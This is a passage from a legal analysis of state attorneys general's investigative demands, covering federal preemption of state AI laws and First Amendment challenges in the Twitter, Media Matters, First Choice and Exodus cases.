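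Even a formal regulation can fail to preempt state law. In *Cuomo*, the Supreme Court rejected the Comptroller's ban on state lawsuits, even though the Comptroller could rely on a statute about visitorial powers and courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Court ended that deference in 2024, so an agency would now find it harder to preempt state AI laws.

In the order, Trump told agencies to consider making some grants conditional on a state's binding agreement not to enforce a disfavoured AI law while it receives the funds. If a state signed, its own agreement would presumably also require its attorney general to stop investigating violations of that law.

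Two federal agencies have considered preemption. On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement that named Colorado's AI Act, which aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation of AI* (2026) explains the theory. If a state law pushes a company to make its model less accurate, the company may deceive its customers, which federal law forbids. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the commission framed the statement as guidance, not a rule. EFF (2026), the digital rights group that had supported Airbnb, told the commission that it cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. Even if courts accepted the theory, it concerns the answers a model gives users, and a company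 can hand over test records without changing those answers.

In September 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked whether state AI laws were obstructing telecommunications services. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general replied that the commission has no authority over information services like AI (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). Trump's order also asked the FCC to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Such a standard would affect testing records more directly than the FTC's theory does, but it would face the same objection about the FCC's authority.

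Colorado changed its AI law before any court ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement on May 14, 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, said the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. Colorado's attorney general can still issue subpoenas, but has fewer AI-specific duties to enforce with them.

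Congress could do much more, but has not passed a preemption statute. In July 2025, it dropped a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. A House draft described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September 2026 on a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws.

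The effect on subpoenas would depend on the federal statute's wording. If Congress voided a state's AI-specific duties, the attorney general could no longer base a subpoena on a suspected breach of them. The office could still investigate whether a developer had deceived its customers, provided the statute left general consumer protection law alone. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) warns that Congress could undermine such an exception by treating any investigation of a model's behaviour as a forbidden state AI rule. Congress could also copy the National Bank Act and reserve inspections of AI developers to a federal agency, which would end state subpoenas even if states could still sue.

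The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is narrower. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It would preserve generally applicable law, so subpoenas based on ordinary consumer protection statutes would probably survive. On November 19 Trahan, whose party takes control of the House in January 2027, called for a version that would also let states keep AI laws more protective than the federal one.

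## Twitter v. Paxton: a suit brought too early

In 2021 Twitter sued Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, to stop a civil investigative demand (CID) about how it moderated posts. Like Google in Mississippi, Twitter went to federal court before the attorney general had tried to enforce the demand, and it lost for that reason. The judges gave three different explanations of why Twitter could not sue that early. Only the last, that Twitter had not shown any harm to its own speech, still seems fairly sound.

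### Five days after the ban

Twitter permanently suspended President Donald Trump's account on January 8, 2021, two days after the attack on the U.S. Capitol. Paxton tweeted that the company was closing conservative accounts and stood ready to be "the left's Chinese-style thought police". He promised to fight such companies "with all I've got". On January 13 his office issued the CID. Law & Crime reported that Google, Facebook, Amazon and Apple also received CIDs. The Free Speech Center quoted Paxton's complaint about "the seemingly coordinated de-platforming of the President".

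According to Mondaq's *Twitter Challenges Texas AG's Civil Investigative Demand*, Paxton wanted every version of Twitter's terms of service and moderation policies since 2017. He also wanted all of Twitter's communications about Parler, a social network popular on the far right, including any with other large technology firms.

Paxton relied on Texas consumer law, which forbids deceptive trade practices. Twitter executives had said publicly that the company did not moderate posts by political viewpoint, and if that was untrue, they might have misled Texans. Paxton conceded that the statute gave him no power over Twitter's moderation decisions, and said he only wanted to know whether the company described them truthfully. His office said it had been looking into the matter since 2018 because of complaints from the public. Maura Healey had used much the same approach against Exxon, comparing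 the company's public statements with its internal files.

Twitter's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2021) traced the dispute back to May 2020, when Paxton wrote a Fox News opinion piece attacking the fact-check labels on Trump's tweets about mail voting. In September he cited the labels when he urged the Federal Communications Commission to interpret section 230 in a way that would hurt Twitter. Later that month he and nine other attorneys general met Trump at the White House, where Trump said that the states would take "concrete legal action". Twitter argued that the consumer protection theory was a pretext and that Paxton was punishing the company for banning Trump.

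After weeks of talks over the scope of the CID, Twitter sued under Section 1983 on March 8. It argued that the First Amendment protects its choices about what to publish, much as it protects a newspaper's, and that an official may not retaliate against it for those choices. It asked the court to declare the CID and the investigation unlawful and to stop both.

Twitter sued in San Francisco, its home city, although recipients usually have to challenge a CID in the attorney general's state. It argued that Paxton had aimed the CID at a California company, and that he had a Twitter account, whose user agreement requires disputes to be heard in San Francisco courts. Judge Maxine Chesney found that she had jurisdiction over Paxton, mainly because of the first argument. The appeals court called the question difficult and left it open in its first opinion, so Chesney's ruling gives other companies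 only modest support for suing an out-of-state attorney general at home.

### Reisman v. Caplin

Chesney dismissed the case anyway on May 11, 2021, relying on a U.S. Supreme Court tax case, *Reisman v. Caplin* (1964). In that case, the Internal Revenue Service was investigating Martin Bromley. When he refused to hand over his papers, it summonsed the work papers and correspondence of an accounting firm that his lawyers had hired to help with his tax cases. The lawyers sued to block the summonses, arguing that the government was about to seize their trial preparation.

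Justice Tom Clark declined to consider whether they were right. The official who issued a summons could not punish anyone for ignoring it, so the government would have to ask a federal court to enforce it. There, the accountants or Bromley could raise any objection, including attorney-client privilege. If the judge ruled against them, they could appeal, and if the order was stayed, a witness "would suffer no injury while testing the summons". A separate statute made it a crime to neglect a summons, but Clark read it to exclude people who refused in good faith.

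An injunction is an equitable remedy, which courts traditionally refuse if ordinary legal procedure protects the plaintiff well enough. Clark thought it did here, so the Court ordered dismissal "for want of equity".

The Texas CID was similar. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Action* (2021), Chesney wrote that Paxton's office could not penalise Twitter for refusing to comply. If the office went to court, the worst outcome for Twitter would be a finding that the CID was enforceable. Twitter cited earlier suits over retaliatory investigations, but Chesney noted that the people who brought them had faced much worse, such as a $100,000 fine, arrest, or losing a job or custody of a child.

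Her reasoning fits a recipient who worries only about having to hand over documents, as Bromley's lawyers did. Twitter said that Paxton had already harmed it by singling it out, and a later hearing in Texas could not undo that.

### March 2022: too many open questions

Twitter appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In *Twitter v. Paxton*, Nelson (2022) wrote for a three-judge panel that affirmed the dismissal but rejected Chesney's use of *Reisman*. He said *Reisman* was "not about the First Amendment" or ripeness, and that Twitter, unlike Bromley's lawyers, alleged an injury that had already occurred.

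He left open whether that injury was real and relied on prudential ripeness, a doctrine that lets judges postpone a case even if the Constitution would allow them to hear it. Judges applying the doctrine consider whether the issues are ready for a decision and how much hardship a delay would cause.

Twitter argued that its case was ready to be decided because everything it complained about had already happened and only Paxton's motive was in dispute. Judge Ryan Nelson replied that a court could not judge the motive without deciding whether Twitter had deceived anyone. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial statements. If Twitter had misdescribed its moderation, its moderation decisions were a proper reason to investigate, because those decisions made the statements misleading. The suit would therefore force Texas to litigate its whole deception case in California, as a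 defendant, before it had gathered the evidence or decided whether to sue. Nelson worried that executives under investigation for price-fixing could use the same tactic by claiming a right to talk freely among themselves.

On hardship, Nelson accepted that delay might chill Twitter's speech. But Twitter did not have to comply with the CID yet. It could raise a First Amendment defense if Paxton tried to enforce the CID, and it could have asked a Texas court to set the CID aside.

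The concern about derailing legitimate investigations is serious, but the argument goes too far. An official's motives can be mixed, as in Exxon's case. A court could ask whether Paxton would have sent the CID if Twitter had not banned Trump, and leave the truth of Twitter's statements for later. Prudential ripeness was also a weak basis for the ruling. Nelson acknowledged in a footnote that the Supreme Court had questioned whether the doctrine was still valid, because federal courts are supposed to decide cases within their jurisdiction.

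Nelson was more persuasive on a side argument about puffery, the legal term for slogans that are not deceptive because nobody relies on them. Twitter compared its claims of neutrality to the *New York Times* slogan "all the news that's fit to print". Nelson thought a reasonable person could believe what Twitter said about its moderation, so the state could investigate those statements as it could any other business's. A company that publishes specific claims about how it runs its product will have trouble dismissing them later as slogans.

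### December 2022: no injury shown

The full Ninth Circuit refused Twitter's request to rehear the case, and the Texas Attorney General announced the refusal as another defeat for the company. In December 2022, however, the panel replaced its March opinion with an amended one that no longer relied on prudential ripeness and instead held that Twitter had not shown the injury the Constitution requires. For a plaintiff in this position, constitutional ripeness and standing are the same question, because both require a real injury.

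The panel first determined that Twitter was suing over retaliation that it alleged had already happened. It therefore looked for harm that the CID and the investigation had already done, instead of asking how likely Paxton was to go to court. That likelihood matters when a plaintiff fears that the state will enforce a law against it, because the plaintiff can sue beforehand if the threat is credible.

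Twitter mainly alleged chilled speech, meaning that fear of the government made it hold back. Its complaint said that its ability to decide what to publish "is impeded by the persistent threat" of retaliation by officials who disagree with it. The panel found this too vague. The quoted sentence doesn't identify any post that Twitter left up, rule that it softened or discussion that its staff avoided because of Paxton. Another panel had already described Twitter's claim of a chill on its moderation deliberations as "vague" in 2021, when it refused to block the CID during the appeal, according to Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Ken Paxton*.

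Twitter had also submitted an employee's sworn written declaration. The panel considered it speculative because it concerned only what might happen to Twitter's moderation.

Twitter also could not rely on the money and employee time it alleged it had spent responding to the CID. The panel treated these expenses as voluntary because the CID was non-self-executing. This is hard on companies that cooperate. *Morton Salt* gives recipients a reason to negotiate first, but under the Ninth Circuit's approach, the expense of doing so does not help them get into federal court.

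### What a company has to allege

Harm to speech matters in two ways in a retaliation case. To win, a plaintiff must show that the official's conduct would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking. This test is objective, so even an unusually brave plaintiff can pass it. But for a court to hear the case at all, the plaintiff also needs an injury of its own.

The December opinion suggests that Twitter would have had a stronger case if someone with first-hand knowledge had sworn that, because of the CID, the company had dropped a planned rule, stopped labelling a certain politician's posts or told moderators not to put their reasons in writing. Media Matters later persuaded another appeals court that a demand from Paxton had injured it.

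Such evidence may be awkward for a platform to give. Twitter told users that it applied its rules consistently. If it had sworn that it treated certain accounts more leniently to avoid trouble with Texas, users and advertisers might have objected, and Paxton could have cited the statement as evidence that Twitter had misdescribed its moderation to the public. A company that does not change its moderation avoids this problem but has less injury to show. Twitter could perhaps have pointed to an effect on its internal discussions instead, since employees can become more guarded in writing without changing any decision about a post.

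### The reply from *Bantam Books*

Twitter's best answer to the argument that the CID had no force yet was *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, a 1963 Supreme Court decision. A Rhode Island commission on youth morality had sent book distributors notices listing titles it found objectionable. The commission thanked them in advance for their cooperation, reminded them that it recommended obscenity prosecutions, and told them the local police had its list. Several publishers sued, and the Court held that this "system of informal censorship" violated the First Amendment. Twitter argued that an official's threat can likewise suppress speech before anyone enforces it.

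Nelson had distinguished the case in March. The Rhode Island distributors had no hearing and could not get a judge to review the notices, whereas Twitter could object in a Texas court before it had to produce anything. The commission had also accused the distributors of selling objectionable books, while Paxton had not yet accused Twitter of breaking the law. Nelson did not regard even Paxton's promise to fight with "all I've got" as an accusation. The difference in procedure matters less, however, if the recipient would rather change its behaviour than spend a year in court.

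Press and civil-liberties groups took Twitter's side for that reason. The Reporters Committee's *Texas attorney general's Twitter investigation threatens First Amendment guarantees, RCFP argues* (2021) described the group's trial-court brief, which the Center for Democracy and Technology joined. If a state can demand a platform's internal deliberations because it dislikes an editorial decision, news organisations have reason to fear the same treatment. EFF joined a brief on appeal, as did PEN America, the National Coalition Against Censorship and the R Street Institute, a think tank. EFF argued that a burdensome investigation can be enough to make a website follow the government's editorial line. It supported Twitter even though it had criticised platforms for removing posts by journalists and human rights activists.

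### After the Supreme Court's 2026 decision

In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let a nonprofit sue over a demand for its donors' identities before any state court had enforced the demand. The opinion does not mention Twitter's case, so its effect on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning has to be inferred.

The argument that a non-self-executing demand causes no injury has been weakened most. New Jersey's attorney general had argued that a subpoena without legal force can never injure its recipient. Justice Neil Gorsuch answered that the value of a sword of Damocles is that it hangs, "not that it drops", and cited *Bantam Books* for the point that sensible people take such threats seriously. The Ninth Circuit had not gone as far as New Jersey. Lawyers writing in Law360 (2026) count it among the courts that had already rejected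 a categorical rule, unlike the Fifth Circuit in Google's case. But the panel had relied on the CID's lack of legal force as a reason to find no injury, and that reason now carries much less weight when a demand burdens First Amendment rights.

Chesney's use of *Reisman* would be even harder to defend. Gorsuch gave several reasons why that case does not control suits like these. One, which Nelson had already given, was that its plaintiffs complained only about future harm. Gorsuch added that they could have been heard in federal court once the government sought enforcement. Twitter, by contrast, would have had to raise its objections in a Texas state court, and Section 1983 does not require plaintiffs to go to state court first.

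The requirement for specific facts has held up much better. The nonprofit alleged particular effects on its donors and supported them with two unrebutted declarations. Gorsuch also distinguished an older case, *Laird v. Tatum*, in which the plaintiffs complained that the mere existence of a government programme chilled them. Twitter had a stronger case than those plaintiffs because Paxton had sent it a demand directly, but its sentence about a "persistent threat" from unnamed officials sounds much like their complaint. A law-firm summary, Mondaq's *Supreme Court Paves the Way for State Investigatory Subpoena Challenges*, likewise advises recipients that they "still need facts showing concrete harm".

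The Court may have relaxed the standard for declarations, though. It accepted the nonprofit director's prediction that potential donors "would be hesitant" to give, and a company could argue that its employees' predictions deserve the same treatment. But the Court had nearly seventy years of precedent recognising that demands for donor or member lists deter people from joining a group. There is no comparable line of cases establishing that a demand for moderation policies makes a platform moderate differently, so a company would probably have to prove that effect, while a charity can ask a judge to infer that donors will be deterred.

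The Court did not decide whether money spent answering a subpoena counts as an injury, or whether a credible threat of enforcement is enough for a recipient to sue. The Law360 lawyers consider the second question critical for recipients other than charities protecting their donors. If such a threat is enough, a company like Twitter could sue over the enforcement action it expects without showing that it has already limited its speech.

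## Media Matters and First Choice: when a subpoena burdens speech or association

Media Matters for America, a nonprofit that monitors conservative media, sued Ken Paxton over a civil investigative demand (CID) much like the one he had sent Twitter. Twitter had lost its challenge because it could not point to any speech it had held back, but Media Matters could name articles its editors had dropped, and it won in 2025. In First Choice, decided in April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court also made it easier to challenge demands for the names of a nonprofit's donors. Both plaintiffs were advocacy groups, and an ordinary business can rely on only part of these rulings.

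### An article about advertisements on X

On November 16, 2023, Media Matters published an article by its senior investigative reporter, Eric Hananoki. He had found advertisements for Apple, IBM and other companies next to pro-Nazi posts on X, formerly Twitter. He also wrote that Elon Musk, X's owner, had endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Musk promised "a thermonuclear lawsuit". Stephen Miller, an adviser to Donald Trump, then posted that fraud is both a civil and a criminal violation and that there are numerous conservative state attorneys general. Musk called the post interesting, and Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, replied that his team was looking into the matter.

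X sued Media Matters and Hananoki in Texas on November 20, and Paxton announced an investigation the same day. He relied on the consumer law he had used against Twitter. That law also forbids disparaging another business with false statements of fact, and X accused Media Matters of manipulating data to get its results. Paxton's CID covered documents about Musk's purchase of X, communications with X's employees and with ten other entities, and records of Media Matters' internal operations, spending and funding for its reporting on X.

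A fraud accusation from the injured business is an ordinary reason to open a consumer investigation, and Paxton could have defended the CID on that basis. But his press release called Media Matters a "radical anti-free speech organization", and in an interview he urged other attorneys general to investigate it too. Bailey later sent his own demand.

### Suing a Texas official in Washington

Media Matters has no significant ties to Texas. In January 2024 it sued Paxton under Section 1983 in Washington, D.C., where it has its office, and the trial judge temporarily barred him from enforcing the CID. Paxton appealed, but the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the injunction in *Media Matters for America v. Paxton* (2025), with Judge Harry Edwards writing for the court.

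Paxton argued first that a court in Washington had no power over him. A local statute gives courts there jurisdiction over a "person" who transacts business in the city. Paxton said that a suit against him in his official capacity was really a suit against Texas, and that a state is not a person. Edwards replied that when a plaintiff asks a court to stop an official from violating the Constitution, the official is legally the defendant. As for transacting business, Paxton had hired FedEx and a process server to deliver the CID in Washington, and the delivery had consequences there. He had also aimed the CID at a Washington organisation, so he should have expected to answer for it there.

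Edwards supported this with a brief Texas filed in 2016 backing Exxon against Maura Healey. Texas argued that an official who silences a company with a CID "harms everyone", including people who want to hear different sides of a public debate. By that reasoning, Paxton's CID harmed Media Matters' readers in Washington as well as its staff. Edwards also cited a decision that let a Texas business sue New Jersey's attorney general in Texas over a cease-and-desist letter.

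For a company that wants to sue an out-of-state attorney general in its home court, Media Matters is a better precedent than the trial judge's ruling in Twitter's case, which the appeals court declined to endorse. But the decision rests partly on Washington, D.C.'s own statute, and Edwards relied heavily on the damage to speech. A company that objects only to the cost of answering the subpoena would have a weaker argument for suing at home.

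### The articles that did not appear

Paxton's main argument was that federal courts do not hear early challenges to a non-self-executing CID. Edwards thought this misdescribed the case. Media Matters was complaining about retaliation that had already begun, and its staff had sworn to the effects in detail:

- Hananoki said that his editors had declined to publish two of his articles. He had also stopped pitching related stories and had left relevant details out of others.
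- The editor-in-chief said that Media Matters had changed how it reviewed articles, cut back its reporting and decided not to follow up on the X story.
- The chief operating officer said that staff would not discuss subjects related to the investigation even among themselves. Outside groups had limited their work with Media Matters, which had also paused similar reporting on at least one other platform.

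Judge Karen Henderson agreed that Media Matters could sue, but for a much narrower reason. She considered most of these harms self-inflicted. Paxton could do nothing with the CID until a Texas court agreed to enforce it, and a plaintiff cannot sue in federal court over harm it inflicts on itself for fear of something that may never happen. She counted only the outside groups' second thoughts, because Media Matters had not chosen those.

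Edwards read the Twitter decision as a ruling about thin evidence, while Henderson read it as holding that a recipient's own response to a CID is voluntary. Passages in the decision support both readings. Henderson's view became harder to defend in 2026, when the Supreme Court wrote that a reasonable recipient would "trim its protected advocacy" in response to a subpoena, and cited an earlier case that treated self-censorship as an injury. A recipient that can show both that it became more cautious and that its partners left satisfies either judge.

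### The elements of retaliation

To win a retaliation claim under the First Amendment, a plaintiff in Washington has to prove three things. Media Matters met each of them as follows:

- **Protected conduct.** It had reported on a public figure and on political extremism. Paxton contended that the articles were designed to mislead consumers, but Edwards found no evidence of that in the record.
- **Action that would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking again.** Paxton had opened an investigation, announced it in a hostile press release and sent a sweeping CID.
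- **A causal link between the speech and the action.** Paxton's press release tied the investigation to the reporting. The trial judge also relied on his description of Media Matters as radical and on his appeal to other attorneys general.

The victory is weaker than it looks because Paxton hardly contested the last two elements. He did not dispute in the trial court that the investigation was retaliatory, and on appeal he forfeited both elements by failing to argue them properly. He also argued that a retaliatory investigation can never violate the First Amendment, but he raised this too late, for the first time on appeal. Edwards therefore did not have to weigh evidence of a bad motive against an innocent explanation, unlike the judge in Exxon's case. A retaliation claim would be much harder to win against an attorney general who says little in public and can produce consumer complaints.

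Media Matters also had to justify an injunction before trial. Edwards held that losing free speech rights, even briefly, is an irreparable injury, and that a state may not pursue a worthwhile goal by unlawful means. In a later dispute between Media Matters and the Federal Trade Commission, the D.C. Circuit (2025) noted that by late 2024 federal courts had blocked both the Texas demand and Bailey's Missouri demand as likely retaliation.

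### Why donors' names are different

A group can rely on *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) to protect its supporters' names without proving that the official meant to punish it. John Patterson, Alabama's attorney general, had sued to expel the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People from the state because it had not registered there. He demanded the names and addresses of all its members and agents in Alabama. When the association refused to give him the members' names, a state court fined it $100,000 (over $1 million today). The Supreme Court reversed. It reasoned that forcing a group to reveal its members can restrain association as effectively as more direct measures, because people leave or decline to join, and that Patterson had no interest strong enough to justify this.

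The Court applied the same principle in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California's attorney general had demanded that two charities disclose the names and addresses of donors who gave them more than $5,000 a year, and had threatened the charities with fines and the loss of their tax-exempt status. The Court held that the demand burdened association even though he promised to keep the names confidential, and that the state had not tailored it closely enough to its purposes.

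Those decisions concern whether a state may obtain the names, while *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* concerned when a group may ask a federal court to decide that question.

First Choice is a religious nonprofit that counsels pregnant women in New Jersey and opposes abortion. In 2022 Matthew Platkin, then the state's attorney general, set up a "Reproductive Rights Strike Force", which issued a consumer alert accusing groups like First Choice of giving misleading information about abortion. The alert invited complaints. The state received none about First Choice, but Platkin subpoenaed it in 2023, demanding 28 categories of documents within 30 days. Some categories had as many as 29 subcategories.

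Platkin wanted the name, address, phone number and employer of everyone who had donated to First Choice since January 1, 2021, by any means other than one webpage. He warned twice in the subpoena that failure to comply could lead to contempt of court. He later said he wanted to ask a sample of donors whether First Choice had misled them into thinking it provided abortions. This theory was weak, since one of the pages he considered misleading showed parents holding babies and small children.

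First Choice sued two days before the deadline and supported its case with two sworn declarations. In one, anonymous donors said they would each have been less likely to give if they had known that an official hostile to pro-life groups might learn of their donations. In the other, the executive director predicted that the demand would make it harder to recruit donors. Platkin did not rebut either declaration. The trial judge dismissed the suit because no state court had yet compelled First Choice to hand over anything it considered constitutionally protected, and a divided appeals court agreed.

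The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed on April 29, 2026. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that a demand for donors' identities injures a group "when it is made and for as long as it remains outstanding". Neither declaration identified a donor who had left, and the Court did not require such evidence. It relied on its earlier cases and on common sense about how donors behave.

### New Jersey's defences

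Platkin conceded that a reasonable fear of disclosure can be an injury and that a demand for donors' names can cause it, but he argued that his own subpoena had not.

Gorsuch rejected Platkin's broadest argument, that a non-self-executing subpoena injures nobody, partly because of its effect on donors. He reasoned that First Choice could tell a worried donor only that the state might learn her name, and that a sensible person would take that risk into account. Platkin also cited a rule that landowners must usually wait to sue until officials have decided how a regulation applies to their land. Gorsuch doubted that the rule applied to a free speech case, and said that Platkin had committed himself to a position anyway when he issued the subpoena.

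The trial judge had relied on *Reisman*, the 1964 tax case that the trial court had also used to rule against Twitter. Besides the differences already described in Twitter's case, Gorsuch pointed out that *Reisman* concerned when a court should grant an injunction, not who has standing to sue. He also cited Edwards, who had declined to apply *Reisman* to Paxton's CID.

Platkin also said that First Choice could still raise money privately, because he was not asking about donors who used the one exempt webpage. Gorsuch replied that a government that "takes three limbs but spares the last" still causes an injury. The day before argument in the appeals court, Platkin had offered to accept information about only those donors who gave through two websites. But he reserved the right to ask about the others later, so the offer reduced the injury without ending it. An attorney general who wants to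 end such a suit by narrowing the demand will probably have to give up the donors' names altogether and convince the judge that the office will not ask for them again.

His last argument was that a state court would soon order his office to keep the names confidential. No such order existed, and hackers could still get the names if one did. Gorsuch thought the argument would fail even if secrecy were perfect, because donors may fear the official asking for their names as much as the public. A promise from Patterson to keep their names to himself would not have reassured the NAACP's members.

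Gorsuch also rejected the lower courts' view that First Choice had to raise its constitutional objections in state court first. Congress enacted Section 1983 to guarantee plaintiffs access to federal court. If they had to go to state court first, that court's ruling could preclude their federal claims, as happened to Exxon.

### What the Supreme Court left open

The Court did not decide whether New Jersey may have the donors' names. Gorsuch wrote that the justices were considering only whether the lawsuit "may proceed", although News From The States reported that the Court had found that the subpoena "unconstitutionally chilled" the group's rights. New Jersey can still argue that it needs the names to investigate fraud.

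The Court also did not decide when a federal judge should abstain because of a pending state case. Gorsuch called the abstention doctrines narrow exceptions, but Platkin had not invoked them. The opinion does not discuss subpoenas for ordinary commercial records such as contracts, sales figures or safety reports. Its reasoning depends on the risk that naming a group's supporters will deter them, and records such as price lists do not identify supporters.

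States that supported New Jersey objected that early suits would disrupt routine investigations. The concern is reasonable, because a recipient that sues early can delay an inquiry for years, and the attorney general may have to answer questions about motive before learning whether anyone broke the law. Gorsuch did not mention the states' brief. He came closest to replying when he said that Congress had guaranteed a federal forum and that federal courts have a "virtually unflagging" duty to hear cases within their jurisdiction. This explains why judges cannot turn such suits away, but not how much disruption the suits will cause. The decision's narrowness answers the concern better, because most subpoenas to businesses do not request donors' identities, and an attorney general can often omit that request and still pursue the rest of the inquiry.

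### The fight resumes in New Jersey

Jennifer Davenport, Platkin's successor, said on the day of the ruling that she looked forward to defending the subpoena. The next day she asked a state judge to restart the enforcement case, according to Bloomberg Law's *NJ Seeks to Advance Pregnancy Center Probe Despite SCOTUS Ruling* (2026).

That case had already gone further than the Supreme Court's opinion might suggest. Alliance Defending Freedom, the Christian legal group that represents First Choice, gives its side in *First Amended Verified Complaint for Declaratory & Injunctive Relief* (2026). In June 2024 the state judge ordered First Choice to "respond fully" and called its constitutional objections premature. First Choice produced more than 2,300 pages without naming any donors, volunteers or employees. Platkin asked for sanctions, but the judge refused, finding that First Choice had complied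 by producing documents and stating its objections.

Both sides had reason to hurry in 2026 because a final judgment in state court could preclude the federal claims. Davenport told the state judge that more delay would let First Choice avoid state-court review. First Choice replied that it had sued first. On June 15 it asked the federal trial judge, Michael Shipp, to block the subpoena, according to Bloomberg Law's *NJ Pregnancy Center Renews Subpoena Fight Post SCOTUS Ruling* (2026). The *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiff's Renewed Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) gives July 20 as the motion date.

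Beyond its claims about donors, First Choice's new complaint alleges retaliation and an unreasonable search, and it argues that parts of the subpoena intrude on religious decisions, such as how First Choice trains its volunteers. It puts the cost of a small document review at $28,400. First Choice's best argument about the donors may be that Platkin's demand covered people who gave through church collections, whom a misleading webpage could not have deceived. California lost in 2021 because its demand was too loosely tailored, and New Jersey's has a similar flaw.

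The complaint also describes a donor who stopped supporting another New Jersey pregnancy centre in May 2026, reportedly because he feared that his company would lose state contracts if the state subpoenaed that centre too. The account is second-hand, but First Choice's original declarations lacked this kind of specific evidence.

### Exodus and the state case already under way

Three months after the Supreme Court's ruling, a federal judge in Indianapolis applied it to a demand for far more than donor information. Exodus Refugee Immigration, an Indiana nonprofit that helps refugees and other immigrants settle, received a tip in April 2025 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was planning an operation in Bloomington. An employee called 22 other organisations about the tip, and Exodus closed its Bloomington office for three days. An ICE agent later complained to a lawyer for Todd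 Rokita, Indiana's attorney general, that the operation had produced fewer arrests than ICE had hoped.

In September, Indiana Attorney General Todd Rokita sent Exodus Refugee Immigration a civil investigative demand (CID) with 39 questions and 28 document requests about its clients, partners, funding and communications about ICE. He announced it in a press release the same day. On August 5, 2026, in *Exodus Refugee Immigration, Inc. v. Rokita*, Judge Tanya Walton Pratt of the Southern District of Indiana barred him from enforcing the CID.

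Pratt found that the CID did cover donors, but she held that demands for the names of clients and partners can burden association too. Exodus works with landlords and employers who are willing to take refugees but prefer not to advertise it. Rokita objected that Exodus had not reported any drop in funding. Pratt replied that the test is how reasonable people would react, so the actual response of some donors did not matter. Exodus also had evidence that at one set of sixteen intake appointments, eight people declined its case management services after staff told them about the CID. Rokita blamed Exodus for telling them, but Pratt found no legal support for that argument.

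The judge found the Twitter and Google decisions unpersuasive because they relied on *Reisman* and came before *First Choice*. She was wrong that the Twitter decision relied on *Reisman*, which the appeals court expressly declined to apply. That court's requirement of specific facts may therefore hold up better than her order suggests, though it made no difference to Exodus, which had such facts.

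Rokita also asked Pratt to abstain, because he had filed a petition to enforce the CID in state court a month after Exodus sued. Under a doctrine named after *Younger v. Harris*, a 1971 Supreme Court decision, federal judges stay out of three kinds of pending state case:

- criminal prosecutions;
- civil enforcement cases that resemble prosecutions;
- cases about orders that state courts need in order to do their own work, such as contempt orders.

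Pratt found that Rokita's petition was none of these. He was seeking information, not trying to punish anyone, and he had said in his own press release that an investigative demand is "not an accusation of wrongdoing". Attorneys general often say this to appear fair, but it weakens a later claim that the case resembles a prosecution. The state judge had also paused the petition without deciding anything of substance.

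She followed three earlier rulings. Two concerned Missouri's demand to Media Matters and Virginia's demand to American Muslims for Palestine, which a state court had already held in contempt. The third matters most to businesses because the plaintiff was a gun manufacturer, Smith & Wesson. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed documents about its advertising, and a state court had ordered the company to produce them. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that, even with that order in place, the trial judge should not have abstained. The case shows that a company under a state-court order can get past abstention, but it must still overcome preclusion, which defeated Exxon.

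### Proving retaliation in Indiana

Rokita contested the retaliation claim much harder than Paxton had. People who sue over a retaliatory prosecution must show that the prosecutor lacked probable cause. Rokita proposed requiring Exodus to show that he lacked even "reasonable cause", the low standard that Indiana law sets for issuing a CID. This rule would defeat most claims, since an attorney general can usually find some reason to investigate. Pratt found no authority for it.

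He also argued that an investigation alone can never be retaliation. The Supreme Court has left that question open, and Pratt found no binding decision in his favour. She held that an intrusive CID combined with inflammatory publicity would deter a person of ordinary firmness. An appeals court could still rule differently on an investigation conducted quietly.

Exodus had to show that its speech was at least a motivating factor in Rokita's decision to send the CID. Rokita could then try to prove that he would have sent it anyway. Pratt found that he could not, because ICE suspected Exodus only because of its warnings about the operation. Rokita said that he was also investigating labour trafficking, but he did not accuse Exodus of taking part in it. Pratt considered this reason a pretext, mainly because the demand was so broad and its connection to trafficking so weak. She also cited the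 timing, writing that the CID came a few weeks after the ICE agent's call. But by her own chronology the call was in May and the CID in September, so the timing supports her conclusion less than the breadth of the demand does.

Her injunction covers only this CID and any action against Exodus for not answering it. Rokita can still investigate labour trafficking by other lawful means.

### How far a business can follow

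A company that receives a subpoena for ordinary business records gains little from *First Choice*. To sue early, it would have to rely on the credible-threat theory that the Supreme Court left open and identify a federal right that the subpoena violates.

Some company files do resemble donor lists, however. A subpoena may cover the names of people who use a service to organise politically, or a firm's private discussions with advocacy groups about legislation. Pratt's reasoning about clients and partners could help a company challenge such requests. But she distinguished Exodus's relationships from mere social contact, and an ordinary customer relationship may be no more expressive than social contact. The company would do best to challenge only the requests for these files and answer the rest. It would also need proper evidence that it keeps the information private, which the plastics association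 in California failed to provide.

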